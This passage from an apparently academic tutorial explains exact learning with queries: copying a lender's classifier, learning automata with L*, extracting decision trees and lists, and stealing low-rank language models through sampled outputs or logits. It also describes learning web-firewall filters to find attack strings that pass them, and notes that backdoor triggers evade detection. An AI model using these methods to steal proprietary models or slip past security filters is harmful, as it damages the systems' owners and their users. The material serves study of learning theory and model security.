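Users of the copy may find counterexamples for the broker. Suppose the broker sells the copy's predictions to other firms, and one of them complains that the lender rejected an applicant whom the copy had approved. The broker can give that applicant's profile to its learning algorithm as the answer to an equivalence query.

Angluin cites work by Nick Littlestone that connects equivalence queries with prediction errors. A learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label with its current hypothesis and treats every mistake as a counterexample. A limit on the number of counterexamples therefore also limits the number of mistakes, whatever the inputs and their order. For the monotone formula with 40 terms, the copy could make at most 40 mistakes in total, provided that the broker learns of each one and follows it up with membership queries. The broker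 never needs confirmation that the copy is correct, and needs no assumption about the distribution. If a profile is too rare to appear in any sample, the copy makes one mistake on it when it finally arrives.

This method depends on the broker hearing about each mistake. If the copy approves an applicant, the firm will probably send the application to the lender and discover any disagreement, but an applicant the copy rejects may never apply, so nobody learns that the lender would have approved them. Complaints will therefore mostly concern wrong approvals. The monotone learner's copy errs only by rejecting people, so the learner might receive no useful complaints.

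Angluin mentions a method that suits these complaints better. It learns k-DNF formulas, in which each term has at most k conditions, and it mirrors the k-CNF method. The attacker starts with a copy that approves everyone, then deletes every term that a wrongly approved applicant satisfies. With 40 features and k = 2, the attacker needs at most 6,561 such complaints to make the copy exact.

A firm may complain that the copy approved someone who then failed to repay, but the lender's model might have approved the same person. In that case, if the broker passed the complaint to the k-DNF learner, the learner would delete a term that belongs to the lender's rule and would never restore it. The broker can prevent this by submitting the reported profile to the lender and keeping it only if the two labels differ. This takes one membership query, and the same check works for suspicious profiles from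 any other source. Some interfaces supply useful profiles themselves, for example by returning a rejection together with the nearest profile that would have been approved. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) uses such profiles to extract functionally equivalent decision trees.

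## Learning finite automata

The lender's classifier takes a fixed number of features, so an attacker with enough money could buy the label of every profile. Many other classifiers take strings of any length. A web application firewall, for example, reads the requests sent to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. There are infinitely many possible requests, so no finite table can cover them all. An attacker can still copy such a filter exactly if it is a finite automaton, and the algorithm for doing so is the best-known result in exact learning.

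### Filters as automata

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state. It reads a string from left to right, and a fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the symbol read. The state after the last symbol determines the string's label.

Suppose a filter reads strings over the alphabet {a, b} and blocks every string that contains "ab". Three states are enough:

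| State | What the filter has read so far | Next state on a | Next state on b | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | no a | Waiting | Start | pass |
| Waiting | an a, but no "ab" | Waiting | Blocked | pass |
| Blocked | "ab" | Blocked | Blocked | block |

Programmers usually write text patterns as regular expressions, and every regular expression can be turned into a DFA. Argyros, Stais and colleagues (2016) note in *Back in Black* that regular-expression filters are very popular in industry because they are simple and efficient, although experts consider them a poor basis for a robust filter.

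An attacker sees labels but not states, but it can tell that two strings lead to different states if adding the same ending to both produces different labels. For example, the filter passes both "a" and "b", but when "b" is added to each, it blocks "ab" and passes "bb", so "a" and "b" lead to different states. In the smallest automaton for a given filter, every two states differ on some ending. The attacker therefore needs *access strings*, which together lead to every state, and *distinguishing strings*, the endings that tell the states apart.

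### The L* algorithm

Angluin's L* algorithm, from *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), builds both sets in an *observation table*. The table has a row for each string in a set S of candidate access strings, a row for every one-symbol extension of those strings, and a column for each ending in a set E. Each entry is the filter's label for the row's string followed by the column's ending. At the start, S and E contain only the empty string, ε.

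1. Fill in the missing entries with membership queries.
2. Check that the table is *closed*, meaning that the row of every extension also appears as the row of some string in S. If an extension has a new row, it leads to a state that S does not yet cover, so move it into S and return to step 1.
3. Check that the table is *consistent*, meaning that if two strings in S have the same row, they still have the same row after any one symbol is added to both. If a symbol x makes them differ in the column for the ending e, add xe to E and return to step 1.
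4. Build a hypothesis with one state for each different row in S. From the row of s, the symbol x leads to the row of sx. The entry in the column ε gives each state's label.
5. Submit the hypothesis in an equivalence query. If the answer is a counterexample, add it and all its prefixes to S and return to step 1.

Closedness ensures that every transition has a state to go to, and consistency ensures that it has only one.

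On the "ab" filter, the algorithm starts with three membership queries:

| String | Part of table | ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε | S | pass |
| a | extension | pass |
| b | extension | pass |

All rows are the same, so the table is closed and consistent. The first hypothesis has a single state and passes everything. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample "ab". The learner adds "a" and "ab" to S and fills in the new rows:

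| String | Part of table | ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε | S | pass |
| a | S | pass |
| ab | S | block |
| b | extension | pass |
| aa | extension | pass |
| aba | extension | block |
| abb | extension | block |

The table is closed but not consistent. The strings ε and "a" have the same row, but adding b to them gives "b", which the filter passes, and "ab", which it blocks. The learner therefore adds "b" to E:

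| String | Part of table | ε | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε | S | pass | pass |
| a | S | pass | block |
| ab | S | block | block |
| b | extension | pass | pass |
| aa | extension | pass | block |
| aba | extension | block | block |
| abb | extension | block | block |

The three strings in S now have different rows, and the row of each extension matches one of them. The resulting hypothesis is the three-state filter, and the second equivalence query returns "yes". The table contains the labels of 11 different strings, since some entries, such as "a" followed by "b" and "ab" followed by ε, refer to the same string.

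### Why every wrong hypothesis adds a state

Let n now be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the target, rather than the number of features. If two strings have different rows, some ending separates them, so they lead to different states of that automaton. The hypothesis therefore never has more than n states.

The hypothesis also gains at least one state after every counterexample. Angluin proved that the hypothesis built from a closed and consistent table has fewer states than any other automaton that fits the table's entries. The next hypothesis still fits those entries, but it differs from the old one because it labels the counterexample correctly, so it must have more states.

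The first hypothesis has at least one state, so the learner submits at most n − 1 incorrect hypotheses. Once the hypothesis has n states, it must be correct, because the target also has n states and fits the table. L* therefore needs at most n equivalence queries.

The number of membership queries depends on the size of the table. Let k be the number of symbols in the alphabet and m the length of the longest counterexample. Each counterexample adds up to m strings to S, so S can grow to n + m(n − 1) strings. With the extensions of these strings, the table has at most (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1)) rows and n columns. Angluin summarises the guarantee as a running time polynomial in n and m. The dependence on m matters because the teacher may choose very long counterexamples.

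### Shorter work with long counterexamples

Most of the prefixes that L* adds to S lead to states it has already found. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) mainly deals with machines that cannot be reset to their start state between queries, but it also introduced a more efficient way for L* to use a counterexample. The method uses binary search to extract a single new ending from the counterexample.

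Suppose z is a counterexample of length m. The learner runs its hypothesis on the first i symbols of z, replaces those symbols with the access string of the state it reaches, and queries the filter for the label of the resulting string. When i = 0, the string is still z, so the filter returns its label for z. When i = m, the string is an access string, and its label is the one that the hypothesis gave to z. These two labels differ because z is a counterexample, so the label must change between some value of i and the next. Binary search finds such a change in about log₂ m membership queries.

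At that position, replacing one more symbol changes the label even though the ending of the string stays the same. The parts before the ending therefore lead to different states, although they lead to the same state in the hypothesis. The learner adds the ending to E, and the string that the hypothesis had assigned to the wrong state becomes the access string of a new state.

If the teacher had answered the first equivalence query with 998 b's followed by "ab", the original L* would have put all 1,000 prefixes into S and made 3,005 membership queries. With the binary search, the learner would have made about ten queries to find the ending "b" and the same 11 as before to fill the table.

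Argyros and colleagues bound this version at n²(k + 1) + n log m membership queries. For n = 100 states, k = 256 symbols and counterexamples of up to m = 1,000 symbols, that is about 2.6 million queries, or $257 at Amazon's old price. The bound for the original L* is about 2.5 billion queries, or $255,000.

Researchers have since improved the practical performance more than the worst case. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L#, an algorithm that replaces the table with a tree of all the answers received so far and looks for pairs of nodes that give different answers for the same ending. L# needs on the order of kn² + n log m queries, the same as the best earlier methods, and was competitive with highly optimised implementations of them on standard benchmarks.

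### Testing a hypothesis without a teacher

An attacker can replace the equivalence queries with random samples, but then it only gets an approximate copy. If it knows an upper bound on the number of states, it can get an exact copy through *conformance testing*, which produces a finite list of test strings. Any filter within the bound that agrees with the hypothesis on those strings agrees with it on every string. Chow and Vasilevskii devised the classic version, the *W-method*. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes conformance testing as a common way to replace the teacher.

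Suppose the target may have up to e more states than the hypothesis. In the form given by *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), every test string has three parts:

- an access string for one of the hypothesis's states
- any sequence of at most e + 1 symbols
- one of the distinguishing strings

The first part takes the filter to a known state, the second explores from there, and the third checks which state the filter has reached.

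For the "ab" filter, the access strings are ε, "a" and "ab", and the distinguishing strings are ε and "b". With e = 0, the tests are exactly the 11 strings already in the final table. An attacker who knows the filter has at most three states can therefore skip the second equivalence query and needs no further labels.

The cost rises quickly if the filter may have more states:

| Extra states allowed | Tests, alphabet {a, b} | Tests, 128 characters | Price for 128 characters |
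| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11 | 767 | $0.08 |
| 1 | 23 | 98,177 | $10 |
| 2 | 47 | 12,566,657 | $1,257 |
| 3 | 95 | 1,608,532,097 | $160,853 |

Each extra state multiplies the number of tests by about the size of the alphabet. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the part of the construction that causes this growth is unavoidable. Suppose the filter's developer has added a back door that lets through any request beginning with a secret password. Recognizing the password takes roughly one extra state per character, and searching for it is like searching for the lender's single secret profile.

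The tests do catch many filters that exceed the limit. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) proves that, for some variants of the W-method that use fewer tests, the guarantee covers any target whose states all lie within a given number of symbols of those that the access strings reach. The number of extra states in such a target can grow exponentially with that distance. Even so, the paper describes conformance testing as the main bottleneck in applications of automata learning.

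The attacker also doesn't need equivalence queries if random strings visit every state. In *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, the learner begins with one long random string. If the target passes through all its states while reading that string, the learner can copy the target exactly in polynomial time using only membership queries. For the filter over {a, b}, 20 random letters are almost always enough, because only 21 of the 1,048,576 strings of that length don't contain "ab". With 128 equally likely characters, "ab" takes an average of 16,384 characters to appear, and a ten-character password would take about 10²¹.

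Both methods rest on an assumption that the attacker cannot check with queries, because after any finite number of tests, some larger automaton agrees with all the answers but differs on a longer string.

### Web filters in practice

Argyros and colleagues tested automata learning on 15 real filters of the kind that web firewalls such as ModSecurity and PHPIDS use against malicious scripts and database commands. The standard algorithm needed a very large number of queries because it tries every character in every state. A filter that handles two-byte characters has 65,536 transitions per state, most of which lead to the same state.

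Their algorithm learns *symbolic automata*, whose transitions carry conditions such as "any character except <". It assumes that characters it has not tried in a state behave like the majority until a counterexample shows otherwise. Each counterexample reveals either a new state or a wrong condition on a transition. On the 15 filters, the algorithm used on average 15 times fewer queries than the standard algorithm. However, it needs more equivalence queries because some counterexamples only correct a transition without adding a state.

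They replaced these equivalence queries with a check suited to an attacker looking for a way past the filter. The attacker starts with a grammar that generates attack strings, picks a string that the current copy would let through, and sends it to the real filter. If the filter blocks the string, it is a counterexample and learning continues. If the filter lets it through, the attacker has found a working attack and no longer needs the copy. Each equivalence query therefore takes a single membership query.

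When no attack in the grammar could get past the filter, the method still found 90% of the filter's states on average. This result is weaker than exact learning and does not measure fidelity, since the missing states could affect many strings or very few. The check also detects errors in only one direction. If the copy blocks a harmless request that the real filter passes, no attack string will reveal the mistake.

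The same team learned models of *sanitizers*, programs that rewrite dangerous input into a harmless form. The models are automata that produce output as they read, so each query returns a whole string instead of one label. They inferred models of the HTML encoders used by Twitter, Facebook and Microsoft Outlook without access to their code. The models of the Twitter and Facebook encoders matched a standard PHP function, whereas the Outlook encoder differed from Microsoft's published library. In *Verifying Sanitizer Correctness through Black-Box Learning*, Lathouwers, Everts and Huisman (2020) used a similar approach to compare a sanitizer's learned model with a model of what it should do.

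Argyros and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss hidden behaviour, including back doors that open only for a "magic string".

### Automata from neural networks

A *recurrent neural network* also reads a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, which plays the same role as an automaton's state but can take an enormous number of values. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) ran L* on trained recurrent networks and used the networks' outputs to answer membership queries.

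To answer equivalence queries, they divided the space of hidden states into a small number of regions and treated each region as one state. They then compared this simplified network with the hypothesis. When the two disagreed, either the hypothesis was wrong, which gave L* a counterexample, or one region had merged hidden states that behave differently, and the method split it. The method found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on its test set, but the extraction soon found short strings that it misclassified.

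This equivalence test requires access to the hidden states, which a prediction interface does not provide, so an outside attacker would have to use random samples or conformance tests instead. Even with that access, passing the test does not prove equivalence, because the regions may be too coarse to reveal a disagreement. A network also may not correspond to any automaton of manageable size.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no single hidden state that they update from symbol to symbol. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore track the model's internal representations as it processes a string and use L* to turn the observed behaviour into a DFA. They aim to interpret a model, and an outside attacker would again lack access to these representations.

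### From labels to numbers

Suppose a filter returns the number of times "ab" occurs in the string instead of blocking it. No DFA can compute this count, because it has no upper limit and a DFA has only finitely many states. But consider the infinite table with a row for every beginning u and a column for every ending v. Each entry is the count for the combined string uv, which is the count in u plus the count in v, plus one if u ends in "a" and v starts with "b". Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the rows for ε, "a" and "ab". For instance, the row for "aba" is the row for "ab" plus the row for "a" minus the row for ε. With the ending "b", this gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, the count for "abab".

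The table's *rank* is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built in this way, here 3. A function has a table of finite rank r exactly when a *weighted automaton* with r states computes it. This automaton keeps r numbers instead of a single current state and updates them with a fixed linear rule at each symbol.

L* needs only one major change to learn these functions. The learner checks whether a row is a weighted sum of earlier rows, rather than whether it equals one of them. *Learning Functions Represented as Multiplicity Automata* (Beimel, Bergadano and colleagues, 2000) shows that each counterexample raises the rank of the learner's table by at least one. The learner therefore needs at most r counterexamples, and its final copy is exact. Each membership query must return the function's exact value.

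### Language models with low rank

A language model assigns a probability to every continuation of a text. These probabilities also form a table, with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation. The table has low rank if the text comes from a *hidden Markov model*, a random process that moves between r unseen states and produces a symbol at each step. The beginning affects the continuation only through the probabilities of the r states, so every row is a weighted sum of r fixed rows, one per state.

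*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for copying any model whose table has low rank. In each query, the attacker submits the beginning of a text and receives one continuation sampled from the model. The algorithm needs no equivalence queries. An earlier algorithm by Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of query but worked only for models that met an additional condition.

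The result is approximate because the attacker must estimate probabilities from samples. Estimating a probability near one half to within a percentage point takes about 10,000 samples. The copy's distribution over whole texts of a fixed length is close to the original's in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of texts. The number of queries is polynomial in the rank, the length of the text, the size of the alphabet and the inverse of the permitted error.

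Small errors matter much more here than in the exact case. If a row is 100 times one basic row minus 99 times another, an error of one percentage point in each basic row can make the result useless. Liu and Moitra choose basic rows, called a *barycentric spanner*, that keep these weights small. Errors could still build up as the copy generates one symbol after another, so at each step the algorithm replaces its estimate with a nearby valid probability distribution.

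Real language models may not have low rank in this sense. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied a different table in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Its entries are *logits*, the scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). They found that a low-rank table approximates this one well for a wide range of modern models. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

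In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same three researchers turned this finding into a learning algorithm. The attacker submits a sequence of tokens and receives the logits for the next one, which provide far more information than a single sampled continuation. The algorithm efficiently produces an approximate copy of any model with approximately low logit rank. Queries matter because some of these models can encode problems that researchers believe are intractable from random samples alone. One example is finding a hidden set of bits from labels that give the set's parity but are sometimes wrong.

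## Decision lists and decision trees from class labels alone

As before, n is the number of yes/no features in the lender's classifier. Lenders who want a model that staff can read often choose a decision tree or an ordered list of rules. A learner can identify either with polynomially many queries, but the kind of query it needs depends on what it knows about the target's shape. The efficient methods for general trees return a hypothesis that is not itself a tree.

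### Rules in order of priority

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) defined a *decision list* as a sequence of rules, each with a condition and a label. An input gets the label of the first rule whose condition it meets, so rules for exceptions come before rules for general patterns. The last condition is always true, so every input gets a label. In a *k-decision list*, each condition is an AND of at most k features or negated features.

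The lender's original rule is a 2-decision list with four rules:

1. Missed a payment and has a guarantor: approve.
2. Missed a payment: reject.
3. Has a salary: approve.
4. Everyone else: reject.

No 1-decision list computes this rule, because the first useful condition in such a list would have to determine the output by itself, and no single feature does.

Every k-DNF formula can be written as a k-decision list in which each term becomes an "approve" rule and the last rule rejects everyone else. Swapping the labels negates a list, so k-decision lists also include every k-CNF formula. Rivest argued that they include functions outside both classes as well. His proof relied on a false claim, but Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, proved a stronger theorem that implies his result.

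### Demoting the rules that fail

Equivalence queries alone are enough to learn decision lists. Let N be the number of permitted conditions, including "everyone". For n = 40, N is 81 if k = 1 and 3,201 if k = 2. Simon, in *Learning Decision Lists and Trees with Equivalence-Queries*, proved that N² queries suffice, and Castro and Balcázar (1995), in *Simple PAC Learning of Simple Decision Lists*, report an equivalence-query algorithm that they and Simon found independently. A simple method with a similar bound works as follows:

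1. Write down all 2N possible rules, pairing each condition with each label, and put them all on level 1.
2. Submit the list that sorts the rules by level, with some fixed order within each level.
3. If the answer is a counterexample, find the rule that gave it the wrong label, move that rule down one level and return to step 2.

Suppose the target list has r rules, numbered from the top. The target's rule j never falls below level j. To do so, it would have to mislabel a counterexample while on level j. The target gives this input a different label, so some earlier target rule i applies to it. But rule i has not fallen below level i, which is above level j, so the hypothesis would have used rule i before reaching rule j.

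The target's last rule applies to every input and stays on level r or above, so the hypothesis never reaches a rule on level r + 1. Each of the 2N rules therefore moves down at most r times, and the learner, which doesn't need r as an input, receives at most 2Nr counterexamples. For a list of ten rules over 40 features, the bound is 1,620 if k = 1 and 64,020 if k = 2.

Suppose the target is "guarantor: approve; missed payment: reject; everyone else: approve", and the learner knows these are the only three conditions. Within each level, the learner puts "everyone" first, then "missed", then "guarantor", with "reject" before "approve". The table leaves out rules that never apply.

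| Query | Hypothesis | Counterexample | Rule moved down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | everyone: reject | neither feature | everyone: reject, to level 2 |
| 2 | everyone: approve | missed only | everyone: approve, to level 2 |
| 3 | missed: reject; guarantor: reject; everyone: reject | both features | missed: reject, to level 2 |
| 4 | missed: approve; guarantor: reject; everyone: reject | missed only | missed: approve, to level 2 |
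| 5 | guarantor: reject; everyone: reject | both features | guarantor: reject, to level 2 |
| 6 | guarantor: approve; everyone: reject | neither feature | everyone: reject, to level 3 |
| 7 | guarantor: approve; everyone: approve | missed only | everyone: approve, to level 3 |
| 8 | guarantor: approve; missed: reject; everyone: reject | neither feature | everyone: reject, to level 4 |
| 9 | guarantor: approve; missed: reject; everyone: approve | none | |

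The three correct rules end on levels 1, 2 and 3, which are their positions in the target. With only two features, requesting all four labels would have taken fewer queries. The method saves queries when there are many features, because the number it needs grows with the number of conditions rather than the number of profiles.

Membership queries alone are not enough, since a 1-decision list can encode a secret profile, and Angluin's adversary then forces 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

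If an approximate copy will do, the broker needs only the labels of ordinary applicants. Rivest's greedy algorithm looks for a condition that one or more applicants in the sample meet, all with the same label. It makes this condition and label the next rule, removes those applicants and repeats. A suitable condition always exists, because the first rule of the target that applies to anyone left in the sample provides one. A 1-decision list needs each feature at most once, so there are fewer than e¹⁶⁷ such lists over 40 features. By the general sampling bound that Servedio gives, any list that fits about 17,000 random applicants is wrong on at most 1% of applicants, with 95% confidence. Those labels cost $1.70 at Amazon's old price.

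### From lists to trees

A tree with many leaves may be almost as simple as a list. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler measured this simplicity by the *rank* of a tree. A leaf has rank 0. If the two branches below a node have different ranks, the node has the higher rank, and if they have the same rank, the node's rank is one higher. The tree that checks a secret profile has n + 1 leaves but rank 1, whereas the lender's four-leaf tree has rank 2. Raising the rank by one requires two branches of equal rank, so a tree of rank r has at least 2ʳ leaves, and a tree with s leaves has rank at most log₂ s.

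Blum observed that any tree of rank r is also an r-decision list. The conversion starts at the root and always moves to the branch of lower rank. The rank falls at every step, so the path reaches a leaf after at most r tests. This path becomes the first rule of the list. The leaf is then deleted, the branch beside it takes their parent's place, and the process repeats. The tree's rank never rises, so every rule has at most r tests, and a tree with s leaves gives a list of s rules. This procedure can turn the lender's tree into the list of four rules above.

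The demotion method therefore also learns trees of bounded rank from equivalence queries alone. It needs at most 128,040 counterexamples for a rank-2 tree with 20 leaves and 40 features. Simon's bound for trees of rank r over N base functions is about N²ʳ queries.

The number of counterexamples and the running time both rise steeply with the rank. A tree of 100 leaves can have rank 6. With n = 40 features, there are 268 million conditions of up to six features, so the demotion method might need 54 billion counterexamples. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm finds a tree of rank r that fits m random examples in time of order m(n + 1)²ʳ. For the same n, that is about 2.8 million steps per example at rank 2 and about 2 × 10¹⁹ at rank 6.

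Part of this growth is unavoidable for a learner that knows only the rank. In *On the Number of Examples and Stages Needed for Learning Decision Trees*, Simon calculated the largest number of profiles that trees of rank r can label in every possible way. It equals the number of ways to choose at most r of the n features, which is 821 for rank 2 and about 4.6 million for rank 6 when n = 40. An adversary can return these profiles one at a time, each with the opposite label to the one the hypothesis predicts, so equivalence queries alone may require that many counterexamples.

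### Trees of limited depth

With membership queries alone, the broker can copy a tree exactly if it knows that the tree is shallow. A tree's *depth* d is the largest number of tests on any path. At least one in 2ᵈ of all possible profiles follows each path, so a shallow tree cannot treat a single profile as an exception. Kushilevitz and Mansour used this fact in an algorithm that takes time polynomial in n and 2ᵈ. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019) describe the algorithm in detail in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*.

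We write "approve" as +1 and "reject" as −1. For any set A of features, the *parity* χ_A(x) is +1 if an even number of the features in A are 1 in profile x, and −1 otherwise. Every function f on n-bit profiles has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ parities, called its *Fourier expansion*. The weight of χ_A, called its coefficient, is the average of f(x)χ_A(x) over all profiles x.

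For the lender's rule, let M be −1 if the applicant missed a payment and +1 otherwise, and define G and S in the same way for the guarantor and the salary. Then (1 − M)/2 is 1 for applicants who missed a payment and 0 for the others, while (1 + M)/2 does the opposite. The rule is therefore

f = −G(1 − M)/2 − S(1 + M)/2 = −½G + ½MG − ½S − ½MS.

With 40 features there are about 1.1 trillion parities, but only four have non-zero coefficients.

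The same calculation works for any tree of depth d. Each leaf contributes a product of at most d factors of the form (1 ± (−1)^x)/2. A product of k factors expands into 2ᵏ parities, each with coefficient ±2⁻ᵏ, which is a multiple of 2⁻ᵈ because k ≤ d. The tree has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so the sum over leaves has at most 4ᵈ non-zero coefficients, all multiples of 2⁻ᵈ. The learner can therefore estimate a coefficient from random queries and round it to the exact value.

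The algorithm still has to find the non-zero coefficients among 2ⁿ candidates, one for each set A of features. It goes through the features in order and decides whether each belongs to A. After each decision, it estimates the sum of the squared coefficients for all sets that agree with the decisions so far. If the sum is 0, it discards those sets. The squares of all coefficients add up to 1, because f² is always 1.

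For the lender's rule, the search first splits the sets by whether they contain M, and each half has F = ½. Splitting each half by G gives four groups, each with F = ¼. After the split by S, only the four correct sets remain. The other 37 features do not affect the label, so including any of them gives F = 0.

To estimate F, the learner draws random values x for the features it has not yet decided on, and two independent random settings, y and z, of the features it has. It queries the labels of the profiles (y, x) and (z, x), then multiplies the two labels by each other and by the parities of y and z over the features included so far. The average of this product is F. For a fixed x, the average over y of the label times the parity keeps only the part of f that belongs to the group. Because y and z are independent, the average of the full product for that x is the square of this part, and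 averaging the square over x gives the sum of the squared coefficients.

F is a multiple of 4⁻ᵈ, so rounding an estimate to the nearest multiple gives F exactly if the error is less than half of 4⁻ᵈ. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon bound the total number of queries at order 2⁶ᵈ·n·(log(n/δ) + d), where δ is the probability of failure. The algorithm outputs a weighted sum of parities that matches the target exactly.

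This can cost more than buying every label. For n = 40 and δ = 0.05, the standard sampling bound gives about 27 million queries for a tree of depth 2, which would cost $2,700. For depth 5 it gives about ten trillion queries, nine times the number of labels in the full table.

At this size, a cruder attack that first identifies the relevant features is much cheaper. If a feature affects the label of a depth-d tree at all, changing it changes the label of at least one in 4ᵈ profiles, because the tree with the feature set to 0 and the tree with it set to 1 together make at most 2d tests on any profile. For depth 5, the broker can take 6,845 random profiles and change each of the 40 features of each profile, one at a time. This finds every relevant feature with 95% confidence and costs about $28. The broker then buys one label for each combination of those features. With 15 relevant features,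 these labels cost another $3.28. A depth-5 tree has at most 31 relevant features, for which the labels would cost about $215,000, still far less than the full table.

For larger n, Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon find relevant features by binary search. The learner takes two profiles with different labels and changes half of the features on which they differ. The new profile must have a different label from one of the original two, so the learner repeats the step with those two profiles until they differ in a single feature, which must be relevant. Finding one relevant feature among a million takes at most 20 queries. Their fastest randomised method needs about 4ᵈ + 2ᵈ log n queries in total, up to factors polynomial in d. Any method needs at least on the order of 2ᵈ log n queries.

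Limited depth also means that random testing can detect an inexact copy with high probability. Two trees of depth d that compute different functions disagree on at least one in 4ᵈ profiles, so a wrong copy of depth 5 passes 3,068 uniformly random tests less than 5% of the time.

### Any tree, with both kinds of query

A learner that can make both membership and equivalence queries can identify any decision tree in time polynomial in n and the number of leaves, however deep the tree is. Bshouty's *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993) proved this, solving an open problem. The method treats a tree as an AND of formulas, each monotone relative to some starting profile. In an ordinary monotone formula, the starting profile is all 0s, and changing features from 0 to 1 can only help an applicant. If the formula is monotone relative to another profile, changing features away from their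 values in that profile can only help.

The learner keeps a set of *reference profiles*, each with its own DNF formula:

1. Submit the AND of all the current formulas. At first there are none, so this approves everyone.
2. If the lender rejects the counterexample, make it a new reference profile with the formula "reject everyone".
3. If the lender approves the counterexample, take each reference profile whose formula rejects it. Starting again from the counterexample each time, change its features one by one to the reference's values, keeping each change that leaves the profile approved, until no single change does. The features that still differ form a new term. Add it to that reference's formula.

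For the lender's rule, let the three bits stand for a missed payment (m), a guarantor (g) and a salary (s):

| Query | Hypothesis | Counterexample | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | approve everyone | 000, rejected | new reference 000 |
| 2 | reject everyone | 111, approved | moving towards 000 stops at 001, add s |
| 3 | s | 110, approved | no change possible, add (m AND g) |
| 4 | s OR (m AND g) | 101, rejected | new reference 101 |
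| 5 | reject everyone | 111, approved | no change possible, add g for 101 |
| 6 | (s OR (m AND g)) AND g | 001, approved | no change possible, add NOT m for 101 |
| 7 | (s OR (m AND g)) AND (g OR NOT m) | none | |

The learner also made seven membership queries while moving towards the references.

Each reference profile reaches a different reject leaf of the target tree. Suppose a later reference v reached the same leaf as an earlier reference a. Every approved profile leaves the path to that leaf at some test, so it differs from both a and v on that test. Every term in a's formula therefore contains a condition that v fails, and the hypothesis would already have rejected v.

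Each reference also gets at most one term per approve leaf. Suppose the moves towards a reference end at a profile w that reaches some approve leaf. If w still differed from the reference on a feature that the path to this leaf does not test, the learner could change that feature to match the reference without losing approval. So w differs from the reference on exactly the features whose tests on this path the reference fails, and these depend only on the leaf and the reference.

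For a tree with p approve leaves and q reject leaves, the learner needs at most pq + q + 1 equivalence queries and pq·n(n + 1)/2 membership queries. With 50 leaves of each kind and 40 features, that is 2,551 equivalence queries and about two million membership queries, and the membership queries cost $205. If the broker replaces the equivalence queries with samples of applicants at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this adds about 226 million draws in the worst case, which cost $23,000.

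### Why a tree is harder to produce

The broker can use the final formula to predict labels, but it may also want a readable tree to show customers or regulators. Queries help much less with finding such a tree, because each correction to a formula adds a piece that stays correct, whereas the choice of a tree's root affects everything below it. The lender's rule takes four leaves if the tree tests for a missed payment first and six if it tests for a salary first. In larger trees, such increases in size can multiply.

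Koch, Strassle and Tan proved in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) that finding a small, accurate decision tree is computationally hard even with membership queries. Their learner also receives random labelled examples from a distribution D. If the target is a tree with s leaves, where s is at most proportional to n, the learner must return a tree with at most s leaves that is accurate under D. No learner can do this in polynomial time for every D unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result to learners whose tree may be larger than the target by any constant factor.

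These results concern computation rather than information, because a broker could already have Bshouty's exact formula for the target and still be unable to turn it into a small tree efficiently.

The problem looks easier if the learner needs low error only on uniformly drawn profiles and may return a larger tree. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a membership-query algorithm for this setting that runs in time n^O(log log n). The previous fastest, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm, takes time n^O(log n). For a million features, log₂ n is about 20 and log₂ log₂ n is about 4.3. The new algorithm also works when the target is only close to a small tree.

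The algorithm relies on a feature's *influence*, the share of profiles on which changing that feature changes the label. Blanc and colleagues proved that any decision tree can be pruned, losing little accuracy, until every remaining test uses an influential feature. The influences in a tree with s leaves add up to at most log₂ s, so only a few features can be influential at any node. The learner can estimate influences with membership queries and try only the influential features at each node.

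*Open Problem* (2022), by the same researchers, asks for an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε. They would prefer one that uses only random examples, but such an algorithm would also have to solve a well-known hard problem. A rule that depends on 10 of 1,000 features is a tree with at most 1,024 leaves, but there are about 10²³ ways to choose the ten features, and no known algorithm finds the right ones from random examples in polynomial time. A broker who can invent profiles can start from any two with different labels and find a relevant feature with about ten queries.

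### Labels only, with numeric features

Real credit models use numeric features, such as income and age, as well as yes/no features. A tree tests a numeric feature against a threshold, as in "income above $30,000". The last column of the table shows how much of each result still holds if the features are numeric and the interface returns only labels.

| Class | Queries | Cost | Output | Labels only, numeric features |
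| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-decision lists with r rules | equivalence | at most 2Nr counterexamples | k-decision list | approximate copy |
| Trees of rank r with s leaves | equivalence | at most 2Ns counterexamples, with N conditions of up to r tests | r-decision list | approximate copy if r is small |
| 1-decision lists | membership | 2ⁿ − 1 in the worst case | any | still no efficient exact method |
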